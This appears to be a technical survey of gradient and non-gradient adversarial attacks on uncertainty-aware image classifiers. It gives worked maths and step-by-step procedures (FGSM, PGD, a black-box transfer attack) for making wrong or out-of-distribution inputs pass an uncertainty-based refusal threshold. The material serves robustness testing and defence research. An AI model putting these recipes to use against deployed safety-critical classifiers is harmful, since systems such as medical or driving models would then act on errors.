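# Gradient and non-gradient attacks on uncertainty-aware classifiers, and how attacked inputs pass as in-distribution

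## How classifiers report uncertainty and refuse inputs

An uncertainty-aware classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes and outputs a score for how uncertain that assignment is. If the uncertainty is below some threshold, the system acts on the prediction; otherwise it refuses and hands the case to a person or a fallback procedure. This is useful when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as in reading medical scans or steering a car.

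The uncertainty score also gives an attacker a second target besides the predicted class. Someone who can alter the input slightly can try to change either or both, and a wrong prediction with a low uncertainty score is accepted just as a correct one is. Gradient attacks compute how the model's output changes with each input value and alter the input accordingly. Non-gradient attacks add noise or search by trial and error. What either kind must achieve depends on how the model computes its uncertainty score, which varies widely between model families.

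### From logits to a refusal

A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes ends in K numbers called logits, one per class, with higher values for classes that the input supports more strongly. Most classifiers then apply the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit z and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax outputs are positive and add up to one, so people read them as probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest output, and that output is the softmax confidence.

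High softmax confidence is weak evidence that a prediction is right. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir tested LeNet, a small image network trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, on a 1 rotated in steps. The network classified the digit as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high softmax probabilities for these wrong answers. This happens partly because softmax divides a total probability of one among the known classes, leaving none for "something else".

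A digit from the same source as the training images is an in-distribution (ID) input for this network. An input from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD), such as a picture of a shoe from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing in the same format. Both terms are relative to a training set, and an OOD input need not look odd to a person. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) counts pictures from the collections LSUN and CIFAR-100 as OOD for a classifier of the ten kinds of object in the photograph collection CIFAR-10, although they are all ordinary photographs.

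An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a set limit, to make the model err. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, note that the field has no precise definition. The most common definition is an input that is close to a real data point, by some measure of distance, but that the network misclassifies with a high score. This definition fits attacks on in-distribution inputs, which have a correct class. If the attacker starts from a picture of a shoe, a digit classifier has no correct class for it, and the error is that the system accepts the input at all.

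The system accepts an input x when its uncertainty score U(x) is below the acceptance threshold T, and otherwise declines to predict. Coverage is the share of a set of inputs that the system accepts. It should be high for ID inputs and low for OOD and attacked ones, but raising T to accept more ID inputs also makes the system accept more of the others.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

A classifier can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. For example, a sloppy pen stroke may be halfway between a 1 and a 7, and more training data would not settle which it is. Smith and Gal give the example of a coin flip, for which fifty-fifty is the best possible forecast. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could in principle reduce it. A digit classifier shown an image of a shoe has this kind of uncertainty,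 because nothing in its training set bears on shoes.

The usual yardstick for uncertainty over classes is entropy,

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when every class has an equal share. For three classes the maximum is ln 3, or 1.099. Entropy taken on the final prediction measures total uncertainty. It is high for the ambiguous stroke and, if all goes well, high for the shoe too, so on its own it does not reveal the reason.

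Separating the two takes more than one prediction per input. Suppose there are M versions of the model, all of which fit the training data about equally well, and version m gives the probabilities p_m. Their average p̄ is the final prediction. Because p̄ is an average, its entropy can be written as

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk ln p̄_k

Now replace ln p̄_k with ln p_mk − ln(p_mk / p̄_k), which is the same quantity. The sum falls apart into two pieces:

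H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk ln(p_mk / p̄_k)

The expected entropy, which is the average of H(p_m) over the versions, serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining part is the mutual information between the label and the choice of version, which serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. It measures how far the individual predictions lie from their average and is zero only when they are all the same.

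An example with two model versions and two classes shows how this decomposition works. If both versions output (0.5, 0.5), total entropy is 0.693, all of it expected entropy, and mutual information is zero. If one outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the average output and total entropy are the same as before, but each version's entropy is only 0.056, so mutual information is 0.637.

Neither piece can be negative, so mutual information cannot exceed total entropy. Smith and Gal point out that an attack pushing the average prediction firmly towards any one class lowers total entropy and so forces mutual information down too.

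### Models that average several predictions

A plain softmax network has one set of weights and gives one prediction per input, so its score, either the entropy or one minus the confidence, can only measure total uncertainty. The families of classifiers that follow differ in where they get additional predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys them.

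Bayesian neural networks are the most principled. Instead of one fixed value for each weight, they start from a prior probability distribution over the weights w and use the training data D to turn it into a posterior, which gives more probability to weight settings that fit the data. The prediction averages over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners draw samples of w and average the results. Variational inference draws them from a simpler distribution, typically a Gaussian for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods approximate the true posterior more closely but need much more computation.

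Monte Carlo dropout approximates the same average with less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. The engineer leaves it on after training and runs the same input through the network many times, with a different random part switched off each time. Each pass serves as one of the M versions. Many systems then use the variance of the predicted probabilities across passes as their score instead of mutual information. The two scores are related, since Smith and Gal expand the mutual information as a series and find that its leading term is this variance, up to a constant factor.

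A deep ensemble consists of M networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Five is a common number, and adding more brings little benefit. Training, storing and running the ensemble takes M times the resources of one network. The members reach different solutions, whereas dropout passes and most variational samples stay close to a single solution and so tend to understate epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg treat deep ensembles as the standard for other methods, but caution that the advantage narrows once each member is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

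Researchers disagree about how well mutual information isolates epistemic uncertainty, partly because of small ensembles. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that with N predictions, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic values are mathematically impossible. These combinations occur where the aleatoric value is at most ln(2)/N (about 0.139 for five members), and in that range the two values do not vary independently. They prove the exact boundary for two classes and conjecture it for more. Confident predictions are concentrated in this range. In their experiments with networks of 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty shrank as the networks grew, to roughly 20% for the largest. The aleatoric measure often detected OOD inputs better than the epistemic one, although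 in theory the epistemic measure should do better. It is therefore safest to interpret a reported fall in "epistemic uncertainty" under attack only as a fall in mutual information.

### Models that need a single pass

Repeated passes are slow, and other methods compute an uncertainty score from a single pass. Distance-based models measure how far a new input's features, the network's internal representation just before its output, lie from those of the training data. In Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), as described in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023), the network learns one central point per class. It predicts the class with the nearest point and uses the distance to that point as the uncertainty. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) instead fits a set of Gaussian distributions to the training features. A low density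 at the new input signals epistemic uncertainty, while softmax entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty.

The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. All these methods depend on the earlier layers giving dissimilar inputs dissimilar features. If a shoe's features are close to those of the digit 7, the shoe gets a low uncertainty score. SNGP therefore constrains the earlier layers during training to roughly preserve the distances between inputs.

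### Evidential models

Evidential deep learning (EDL), which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, also takes one pass, but its output describes a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities. For three classes, this distribution can be pictured as a cloud over a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty in one class and the centre stands for equal probabilities. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) presents a related method that additionally trains on OOD examples, and describes the outputs such a model should produce. An easy input should give a tight cloud at a corner, an ambiguous input a tight cloud at the centre, and an OOD input a flat spread over the entire triangle.

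To get there, EDL replaces the softmax with a layer whose outputs cannot be negative and treats output e_k as the evidence for class k. Everything else follows by arithmetic:

- the Dirichlet parameters are α_k = e_k + 1
- the total strength is S = Σ_k α_k
- the uncertainty is u = K/S
- the predicted probability of class k is α_k/S.

With no evidence, every α_k is 1, S equals K and u is 1. In a ten-class example from the original paper, 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the rest give S = 50 and u = 0.2. The "belief mass" of each class is e_k/S, which is 40/50 = 0.8 for that class, and the belief masses and u always add up to 1.

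Training minimises the expected squared error between the true label and class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. For each class, this is the squared error of the predicted probability p̂ plus a variance term, p̂(1 − p̂)/(S + 1), which shrinks as evidence accumulates. A penalty also pushes evidence towards zero where it does not help fit the data. Training uses no OOD inputs, and Gillis and Trappenberg list overconfidence far from the training data as a known weakness of the basic method, even without an attack.

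Ordinary softmax outputs have no counterpart to S, the sum of the α_k. Malinin and Gales show that a softmax network can be read as a Dirichlet model with α_k = exp(z_k) that outputs only the mean. Adding 10 to every logit z_k multiplies every α_k, and therefore S, by about 22,000 but does not change the probabilities.

A Dirichlet also allows the entropy split without any sampling. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean, and Malinin and Gales derive the mutual information in closed form:

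I = −Σ_k (α_k/S) [ln(α_k/S) − ψ(α_k + 1) + ψ(S + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function. When the parameters are whole numbers, ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1) equals 1/(α_k + 1) + … + 1/S, and the expected entropy is the average of these sums weighted by α_k/S. For the parameters (1, 1, 1), the expected entropy is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.8333, and subtracting it from ln 3 = 1.0986 leaves a mutual information of 0.2653. The same calculation for two stronger Dirichlets gives the following.

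| α | Predicted probabilities | S | u | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 30 | 0.1 | 1.099 | 1.066 | 0.033 |
| (28, 1, 1) | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.291 | 0.263 | 0.028 |

The parameters (10, 10, 10) and (28, 1, 1) have the same S and the same u, so a threshold on S or u accepts both. But (28, 1, 1) points clearly to one class, while (10, 10, 10) is a three-way tie, and a system that acts on it will be wrong two times in three if the probabilities are accurate. *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) uses a threshold on total evidence to accept or refuse inputs in one of its demonstrations. Such scores depend on the amount of evidence but not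 on which classes it supports, so extra evidence for a wrong class lowers u exactly as much as the same amount for the right one.

Mutual information barely separates the tie from the clear case (0.033 against 0.028), because it too is low whenever S is large. Total entropy does separate them, but it is identical for (10, 10, 10) and (1, 1, 1), so a digit that resembles several classes gets the same score as an input about which the model has no evidence.

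Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, deal with this by reporting two numbers. Vacuity is u, the lack of evidence. Dissonance measures conflict and is high when several classes have large and similar belief masses. Their formula gives the tie a dissonance of 0.9 and (28, 1, 1) a dissonance of zero. Another possible measure is the differential entropy of the Dirichlet, which is highest when the distribution is flat. It is −0.69, −2.27 and −4.80 for the rows of the table, from top to bottom, so it distinguishes all three.

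These differences are easy to miss on the standard benchmarks, because few of the images are ambiguous. Malinin and Gales found that the scores performed similarly on clean MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then added heavy noise to the MNIST digits in both training and testing, and measured how often an OOD image received a higher uncertainty score than an ID one, where 50% is chance. This figure fell from 98.8% to 58.4% for the entropy of a standard network, but only from 100% to 99.8% for the differential entropy of their Dirichlet model.

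## Specifying the attacker, the acceptance threshold and the measures

Before running an attack, a tester has to decide which inputs to change, what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the model, how large the change may be, where the acceptance threshold lies and what to measure. Published tests differ on all of these. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) examines 16 methods for detecting OOD inputs. It notes that even studies that include adversarial examples do not use uniform attack settings, which makes their results hard to compare.

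### Starting inputs and goals

The attacker can start from an ID input that the model classifies correctly, an ID input that it misclassifies, or an OOD input. The change that helps the attacker is different in each case.

| Starting input | Change the attacker wants | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| ID, correctly classified | Wrong class, low uncertainty | The system accepts a new error |
| ID, correctly classified | Higher uncertainty | The system refuses a good prediction |
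| ID, misclassified | Lower uncertainty | The system accepts an error it would have refused |
| OOD | Lower uncertainty, any class | The system accepts an input that has no correct class |

A confident wrong prediction is usually the hardest of these to achieve. The input has to cross the decision boundary, where two classes tie and uncertainty is high, and then move far enough past it for the uncertainty to fall again. Ledda and colleagues describe one such attack, High-Confidence Low-Uncertainty, which succeeds only if the model's confidence in the wrong class exceeds 95% and its uncertainty is no higher than for the original input.

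An attacker can also manipulate a model's confidence without changing any predicted class. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents the Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), which makes correct predictions less confident and wrong ones more confident. In the paper's example, a lender grants loans only when its model is confident that the applicant will repay, and a saboteur raises the model's confidence in applicants who will default. The model's accuracy stays the same, so monitoring accuracy does not reveal the attack. A conventional attack fails if the input does not cross the decision boundary, but ACE does some damage as soon as one wrong prediction overtakes a correct one in confidence.

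The attack in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) starts from OOD images that the model would have rejected and raises the model's confidence in the class it already favours.

Ledda and colleagues (2023) drop the correctness of the prediction from the attacker's goal. An uncertainty score has no true value to check it against, so they define a successful attack as one that breaks the statistical link between high uncertainty and wrong predictions. They classify these attacks using two standard terms from computer security. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty and violates *integrity*, because the system acts on predictions it should have refused. An underconfidence attack raises the uncertainty and violates *availability*, because the system refuses too many predictions to be useful. A follow-up paper, *On the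 Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of an attacker who makes a hospital's diagnostic model unsure about every patient, which overloads the staff with unnecessary requests for further analysis.

The goals also differ in what the attacker must know about the data. According to the 2024 paper, ACE requires the true label of each input, because the attacker has to know which predictions to strengthen, and the attack by Zeng and colleagues requires knowing which inputs are OOD. An attacker who raises or lowers the uncertainty of every input needs neither piece of information.

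ACE and other mixed goals only combine the two directions, so Ledda and colleagues propose a single measure for all of them, the uncertainty span, which is the gap between the lowest and highest uncertainty an attacker can reach from a given input. If attacks can bring the entropy of an input as low as 0.2 and as high as 1.8, its span is 1.6. The average span over a dataset describes the model. A measured span is a lower bound, because a better attack could only widen it. The paper's displayed definition of the two attacks swaps maximum and minimum, but the loss functions that follow are correct.

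### What the attacker knows

Attackers have roughly four levels of access. An attacker with full access has the network's weights and the code that computes the uncertainty score. One with access to output scores can submit inputs and read the resulting probabilities or uncertainty. One with access only to decisions sees the predicted class, or whether the system refused. An attacker with no access has to prepare the input without first trying it on the system. Full access is the white-box setting, and the rest are black-box.

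Lorenz and colleagues call the white-box setting strictly stronger, and a white-box attacker can indeed do everything a black-box attacker can. But a particular gradient method may still fail on a model that a simpler search defeats.

Whether an attack uses gradients is a separate matter from access, although the two often go together. Barker and colleagues, for instance, describe gradient attacks as typical of white-box settings and noise as more common in black-box ones. The black-box version of ACE does not fit this pairing. The attacker never sees inside the target model and obtains nothing from it but predicted labels. The attack then runs as follows:

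1. Ask the target model for its label on the input.
2. Compute the gradient of the softmax confidence in that label on a substitute, which is an ensemble of other networks.
3. Move the input along that gradient, up or down depending on whether the target's label was wrong or right.
4. Ask the target again. If its label has changed, shrink the step and retry.

This is a transfer attack, which relies on the target responding to the change much as the substitute does. It is black-box, although it uses gradients at every input.

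Non-gradient attacks should also be divided by whether they use the model's output to search for a better input. Some submit many variants of an input, observe the model's response and keep the changes that help. Others only add random noise, such as salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen pixels to black or white. The tester adds the noise once without looking at the output, so the level of access to the model makes no difference. A model that rejects noisy images has passed a test of image corruption, but this is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who searches.

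Hiding the acceptance threshold offers little protection. Zeng and colleagues count an attack as successful when confidence exceeds the threshold, but their algorithm doesn't use the threshold's value. It raises confidence as far as the budget allows.

### The perturbation budget

The budget ε limits the size of the change, and its meaning depends on the norm. For a change δ with components δ_i, one per pixel or colour value,

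L∞ = max |δ_i|  and  L2 = √(Σ δ_i²)

A greyscale MNIST image has 28×28 = 784 pixels, with values here scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 length of √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8. Changing 8 pixels from black to white gives an L2 length of √8, or about 2.83, but an L∞ size of 1. An L2 budget of 2.83 therefore allows both changes, while an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows only the first.

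The same ε can therefore describe very different attacks. On this image, ε = 0.1 permits a change of length up to 0.1 in L2 and up to 2.8 in L∞. If ε is instead the share of pixels that salt-and-pepper noise replaces, 0.1 means about 78 pixels. On a black background, half of those stay black and 39 turn white, which gives a length of about 6.2. A chart that plots several attacks against a common ε axis does not compare them at equal strength unless its makers have converted the units. Even at equal length, a change that follows the gradient generally has far more effect than a random one.

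A 32×32 colour image, as in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 values, so the conversion factor is √3072, or about 55. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tests CIFAR-10 classifiers with budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 128/255 in L2. The L∞ budget allows an L2 length of up to 1.74, compared with only 0.50 for the L2 budget. For one training method, IKL-AT, the average of clean and attacked accuracy is 69.89% under the L∞ budget and 81.37% under the L2 budget.

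Budgets also vary between datasets within a study. In their main tests, Barker and colleagues use an L2 budget of 1.0 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, on the grounds that natural images need smaller changes for a comparable effect. If a change of length 0.1 were spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it would alter each value by less than half of one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file, and rounding would erase it when the image was saved. Real gradient attacks concentrate the change on the values that most affect the classifier's output, so some of it would survive. But low coverage under such a budget is evidence only about very faint changes.

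The attacker's budget also includes computation. ACE needs one gradient per input. Ledda and colleagues (2024) used 150 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input along the gradient and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the perturbation limit. They checked that the attack had stopped improving by then. For black-box attacks, the corresponding limit is the number of queries the attacker may make.

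### Choosing the threshold

One common method sets the acceptance threshold using two validation sets, one ID and one OOD, both kept separate from the final test data. The model scores every input in both sets. For each possible threshold, the tester computes the true-positive rate (the share of ID inputs accepted) and the false-positive rate (the share of OOD inputs accepted). Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Barker and colleagues choose the threshold with the largest difference between the two rates and use it for all tests.

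Suppose the ID and OOD validation sets each have 1,000 inputs, and one threshold accepts 950 ID and 30 OOD inputs. The difference between the acceptance rates is 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. A stricter threshold that accepts 900 ID and 5 OOD inputs gives 0.895, and a looser one that accepts 980 and 90 gives 0.89, so the method selects the first threshold.

The direction of the threshold comparison is easy to get wrong because it depends on the measure. The system refuses inputs whose entropy or mutual information is above the threshold, but it must refuse inputs whose total evidence is below the threshold, because more evidence means less uncertainty.

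The method gives equal weight to a percentage point of ID coverage and a percentage point of OOD coverage, which may not suit the application. If 1 in 100 incoming inputs is OOD, then out of 10,000 inputs the threshold above rejects 495 ID inputs and accepts 3 OOD inputs. That might be acceptable for a medical system but probably not for a photo organiser.

The threshold also depends on the OOD set. Barker and colleagues set theirs separately for each pair of datasets. With plain evidential deep learning, ID coverage of the same MNIST digits was 96.61% when the OOD set was FashionMNIST, 95.42% with KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and 92.73% with EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits). EMNIST is a peculiar choice of OOD data, since 10 of its 47 classes are digits, and a model that correctly reads an EMNIST 7 counts as having made an error. In deployment nobody knows which OOD inputs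 will arrive, so a threshold set with the same dataset used for testing probably overstates how well the model would perform.

None of this measures how a model handles optimised inputs. The 3% in the example is an average over ordinary OOD images, but an attacker does not pick images at random. Of the 1,000 images, 30 pass unchanged, and an attacker who is free to choose the starting image can use one of those. Whether any of the other 970 can be made to pass depends on how far its score can fall within the budget, and the ROC curve contains only the scores of the original images. Two models could have identical curves and the same threshold, yet an attack could leave OOD coverage at 3% in one, where the score changes slowly around each image, and raise it to 90% in the other, where it changes steeply.

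Other methods for setting the threshold have the same limitation. Some users choose the coverage they want on ordinary inputs and set the threshold to match. Zeng and colleagues use a preset confidence level and report the rejection rate on OOD inputs, which is one minus the coverage on those inputs. This rate needs to be reported with the ID coverage at the same threshold, because a model that rejects every input also has a rejection rate of 100%.

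### Measures, and how they can disagree

| Measure | Definition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of a set of inputs that the system accepts | Fixed in advance |
| AUROC (area under the ROC curve) | Chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input | None |
| FPR95 | OOD coverage when the system accepts 95% of ID inputs | Set by the ID scores |
| AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve) | Error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage | None |
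| Attack success | Share of attacked inputs that meet the attacker's goal | Depends on the goal |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) mainly uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), with ID inputs as the positive class. Chance AUPR equals the share of ID inputs in the mix, so a score of 0.9 is well above chance when half the inputs are ID but no better than chance when nine tenths are. That paper also uses AUPR to measure whether confident predictions are more often correct, and Sournac and colleagues similarly use AUROC to measure how well wrong predictions are separated from right ones. Readers therefore need to check which two groups a figure compares.

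**AUROC and coverage.** Suppose every ID input has an uncertainty of 0.1 and every OOD input 0.9. The tester sets the threshold at 0.5, which separates them perfectly. An attack then lowers every OOD score to 0.2. The AUROC is still 1.0 and FPR95 is still zero, because a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2 would separate the two sets. But the deployed threshold is still 0.5, so the classifier now accepts every OOD input, and OOD coverage rises from 0% to 100%.

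**AUROC and FPR95.** Two models can have the same AUROC of 0.90 but FPR95s of 10% and 100%. In the first, 90% of OOD inputs score above all ID inputs and the other 10% score below them, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs accepts only that 10% of OOD inputs. In the second, all OOD inputs score above 90% of ID inputs and below the remaining 10%, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs accepts every OOD input.

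Zeng and colleagues report both the mean entropy of OOD inputs and the rejection rate. A larger drop in mean entropy doesn't always mean that more inputs are accepted. Suppose 100 inputs each have an entropy of 2.0, and the classifier accepts inputs with an entropy below 0.5. An attack that lowers all of them to 0.6 cuts the mean by 70% but gets none accepted. An attack that lowers 30 of them to zero and leaves the rest unchanged cuts the mean by only 30% but gets 30 accepted.

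**Accuracy and AURC.** The risk-coverage curve applies when all inputs are ID and the concern is errors. It plots selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, against coverage. For a network with about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Galil and El-Yaniv show a selective risk of about 0.5% at 80% coverage, so rejecting the least certain 20% of predictions removes most of the errors.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, eight right and two wrong. If the two wrong ones are the least confident, the selective risk is zero up to 80% coverage, and its average over the ten levels of coverage is 0.031. If an attack makes the two wrong ones the most confident, accuracy is still 80%, but the average rises to 0.486.

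Much of that rise comes from the lowest levels of coverage, where a single error among one or two accepted predictions makes the risk 100% or 50%. The variant AUGRC, the main measure in the benchmark by Sournac and colleagues, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number of accepted ones. In the same example, AUGRC rises from 0.03 to 0.19.

Accuracy and AUGRC sometimes order the benchmark's methods differently. The benchmark compares methods of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs, and tests the trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With basic data augmentation, TRADES reaches 52.92% accuracy under attack and standard adversarial training reaches 51.63%. But TRADES has the worse AUGRC under attack (12.82% against 12.32%, lower is better) because it ranks its errors less well.

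Sournac and colleagues report that IKL-AT has a higher accuracy than standard adversarial training (69.90% against 68.05%) but a worse AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85), which they present as a sign that robustness does not bring reliable uncertainty. These figures average clean and attacked inputs. IKL-AT has the better AUGRC under attack (about 11.8 against 12.5) and the worse one on clean inputs (about 4.2 against 3.2), so the deficit in the average comes from the clean inputs. The better figure under attack does not show that IKL-AT ranks attacked inputs well, because AUGRC also falls when a model makes fewer errors. With the basic augmentation, Sournac and colleagues judge IKL-AT's ranking under attack to be degraded despite its high accuracy.

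They also report coverage at a selective risk of 5%. Under AutoAttack, this was 26% for the best of three existing methods. Finding the threshold that gives this coverage requires the true labels of attacked inputs, which an operator does not have. The operator instead uses a threshold set on clean data, and the actual risk at that threshold could be much higher than 5%.

**Different kinds of attack success.** Suppose an attacker starts from 1,000 correctly classified ID inputs and changes the predicted class of 900. The system accepts 250 of those 900, and 50 of the 100 that are still correctly classified. Attack success is 90% if the goal is a wrong class and 25% if the goal is an accepted error, meaning one the system would act on. Coverage is 30%, but this includes the 50 correctly classified inputs. The selective risk is 250/300, or 83%.

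Every accepted OOD input is an error, so coverage under attack is the share of failures, but the system may have accepted some of these inputs before the attack. If it accepted 30 of 1,000 OOD inputs beforehand and accepts those and 400 more afterwards, coverage is 43%, but the attack changed the outcome for 400 of the 970 inputs that the system had refused, or 41%. The two percentages are close because few inputs passed at the start. If a looser threshold had already let through 300, the same final coverage of 43% would mean that the attack changed the outcome for only 130 of 700, or 19%.

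## Gradient attacks on the predicted class, and whether uncertainty reveals them

The best-known gradient attacks are designed only to change the predicted class, not to keep the uncertainty score low. For several years, researchers hoped that a high score would reveal these attacks. Whether it does depends mostly on how far the attack continues after the predicted class has changed.

### FGSM and PGD

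To train a classifier, an engineer adjusts its weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy −ln p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the correct class y. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The software that computes gradients for training can also compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one component per pixel or colour value.

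A small change δ raises the loss by about Σ_i g_i δ_i. If the budget limits the change to each pixel (L∞), this sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x* = x + ε sign(g)

If the budget limits the total length of the change (L2), the best change points along the gradient itself:

x* = x + ε g/‖g‖₂

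Both forms discard the size of the gradient, which can be tiny when the model is confident. To make the model predict a particular wrong class, the attacker computes the loss for that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples*, point out that FGSM is built for speed and does not find the smallest change that works. The gradient at x describes the loss only near x, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead:

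1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α.
4. If the total change now exceeds ε, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest change that is within the budget. Also clip the pixel values to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations.
6. Restart from another random point, and keep the best result of all the runs.

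The two norms differ in the step and the projection.

| | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step | δ ← δ + α sign(g) | δ ← δ + α g/‖g‖₂ |
| Projection | Clip every δ_i to between −ε and ε | If ‖δ‖₂ > ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ |

The step size α and the number of iterations have to suit the budget ε. With an α of 0.005 and 40 iterations, an L∞ attack that starts from the original image can change each pixel by at most 0.2, so a third of a stated budget of 0.3 would go unused. If α is too large, the point jumps around inside the permitted region without settling. Restarts help because a single run may get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. Against an uncertainty-aware classifier, the best result is the wrong prediction with the lowest uncertainty, and a program that keeps the first wrong prediction will usually miss it.

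Two methods closely related to PGD appear often in the older literature. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is L∞ PGD without the random start, and the Momentum Iterative Method (MIM) is BIM with part of the previous steps' direction carried into each new step.

If the model averages several random predictions, the attacker should follow the gradient of the average prediction's loss. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) does this with ten random draws of the weights at each iteration.

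### Uncertainty rises, then falls

A two-class linear classifier shows how uncertainty changes during an attack. Let z = w·x + b, and let the probability of the correct class be 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose the input starts with a margin of z = 4 and the weight vector w has length 4. The L2 attack moves the input in the direction opposite to w, so each unit of distance lowers z by 4.

| L2 distance | z | Predicted class | Confidence | Entropy |
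|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Right | 0.982 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Right | 0.881 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | Tie | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | −2 | Wrong | 0.881 | 0.37 |
| 2 | −4 | Wrong | 0.982 | 0.09 |

If the system accepts only inputs with an entropy below 0.3, it refuses this one at distances between about 0.42 and 1.58. An attack that stops at 1.1 has changed the class, but the entropy there is 0.67, so the system refuses the input. At distance 2 the entropy is 0.09, the same as at the start, so no entropy threshold can accept the original and refuse the attacked version. Mutual information can't be higher than the entropy, so it is also at most 0.09.

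The same happens under an L∞ budget, at different values of ε. If the input has 784 pixels and all the weights have the same magnitude, that magnitude is 4/28, or 0.143, and changing every pixel by ε can lower z by 112ε. The input reaches the boundary at ε = 0.036 and becomes a confident error at ε = 0.071.

An attack that stops as soon as the class changes produces uncertain inputs, because it stops where two classes are nearly tied. DeepFool, for example, does this by design. It treats the classifier as linear and repeatedly steps to the nearest boundary. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack looks for the smallest change that makes the target class's logit exceed every other logit by a chosen margin κ. In the linear example, if z is the difference between the two logits, the attack stops at distance 1 when κ = 0 and at distance 2 when κ = 4.

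Real networks are not linear, but measurements on them show a similar pattern. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran two versions of BIM on networks with Monte Carlo dropout. One stopped at the first wrong prediction, and the other continued for a fixed number of iterations well beyond it. On CIFAR-10, the variance across dropout passes was higher for the attacked image than for the original in 83.4% of cases with the first version, but in only 4.0% with the second. The average L2 length of the change was 0.48 with the first and 2.14 with the second. On MNIST, the share with higher variance fell less, from 99.2% to 60.7%.

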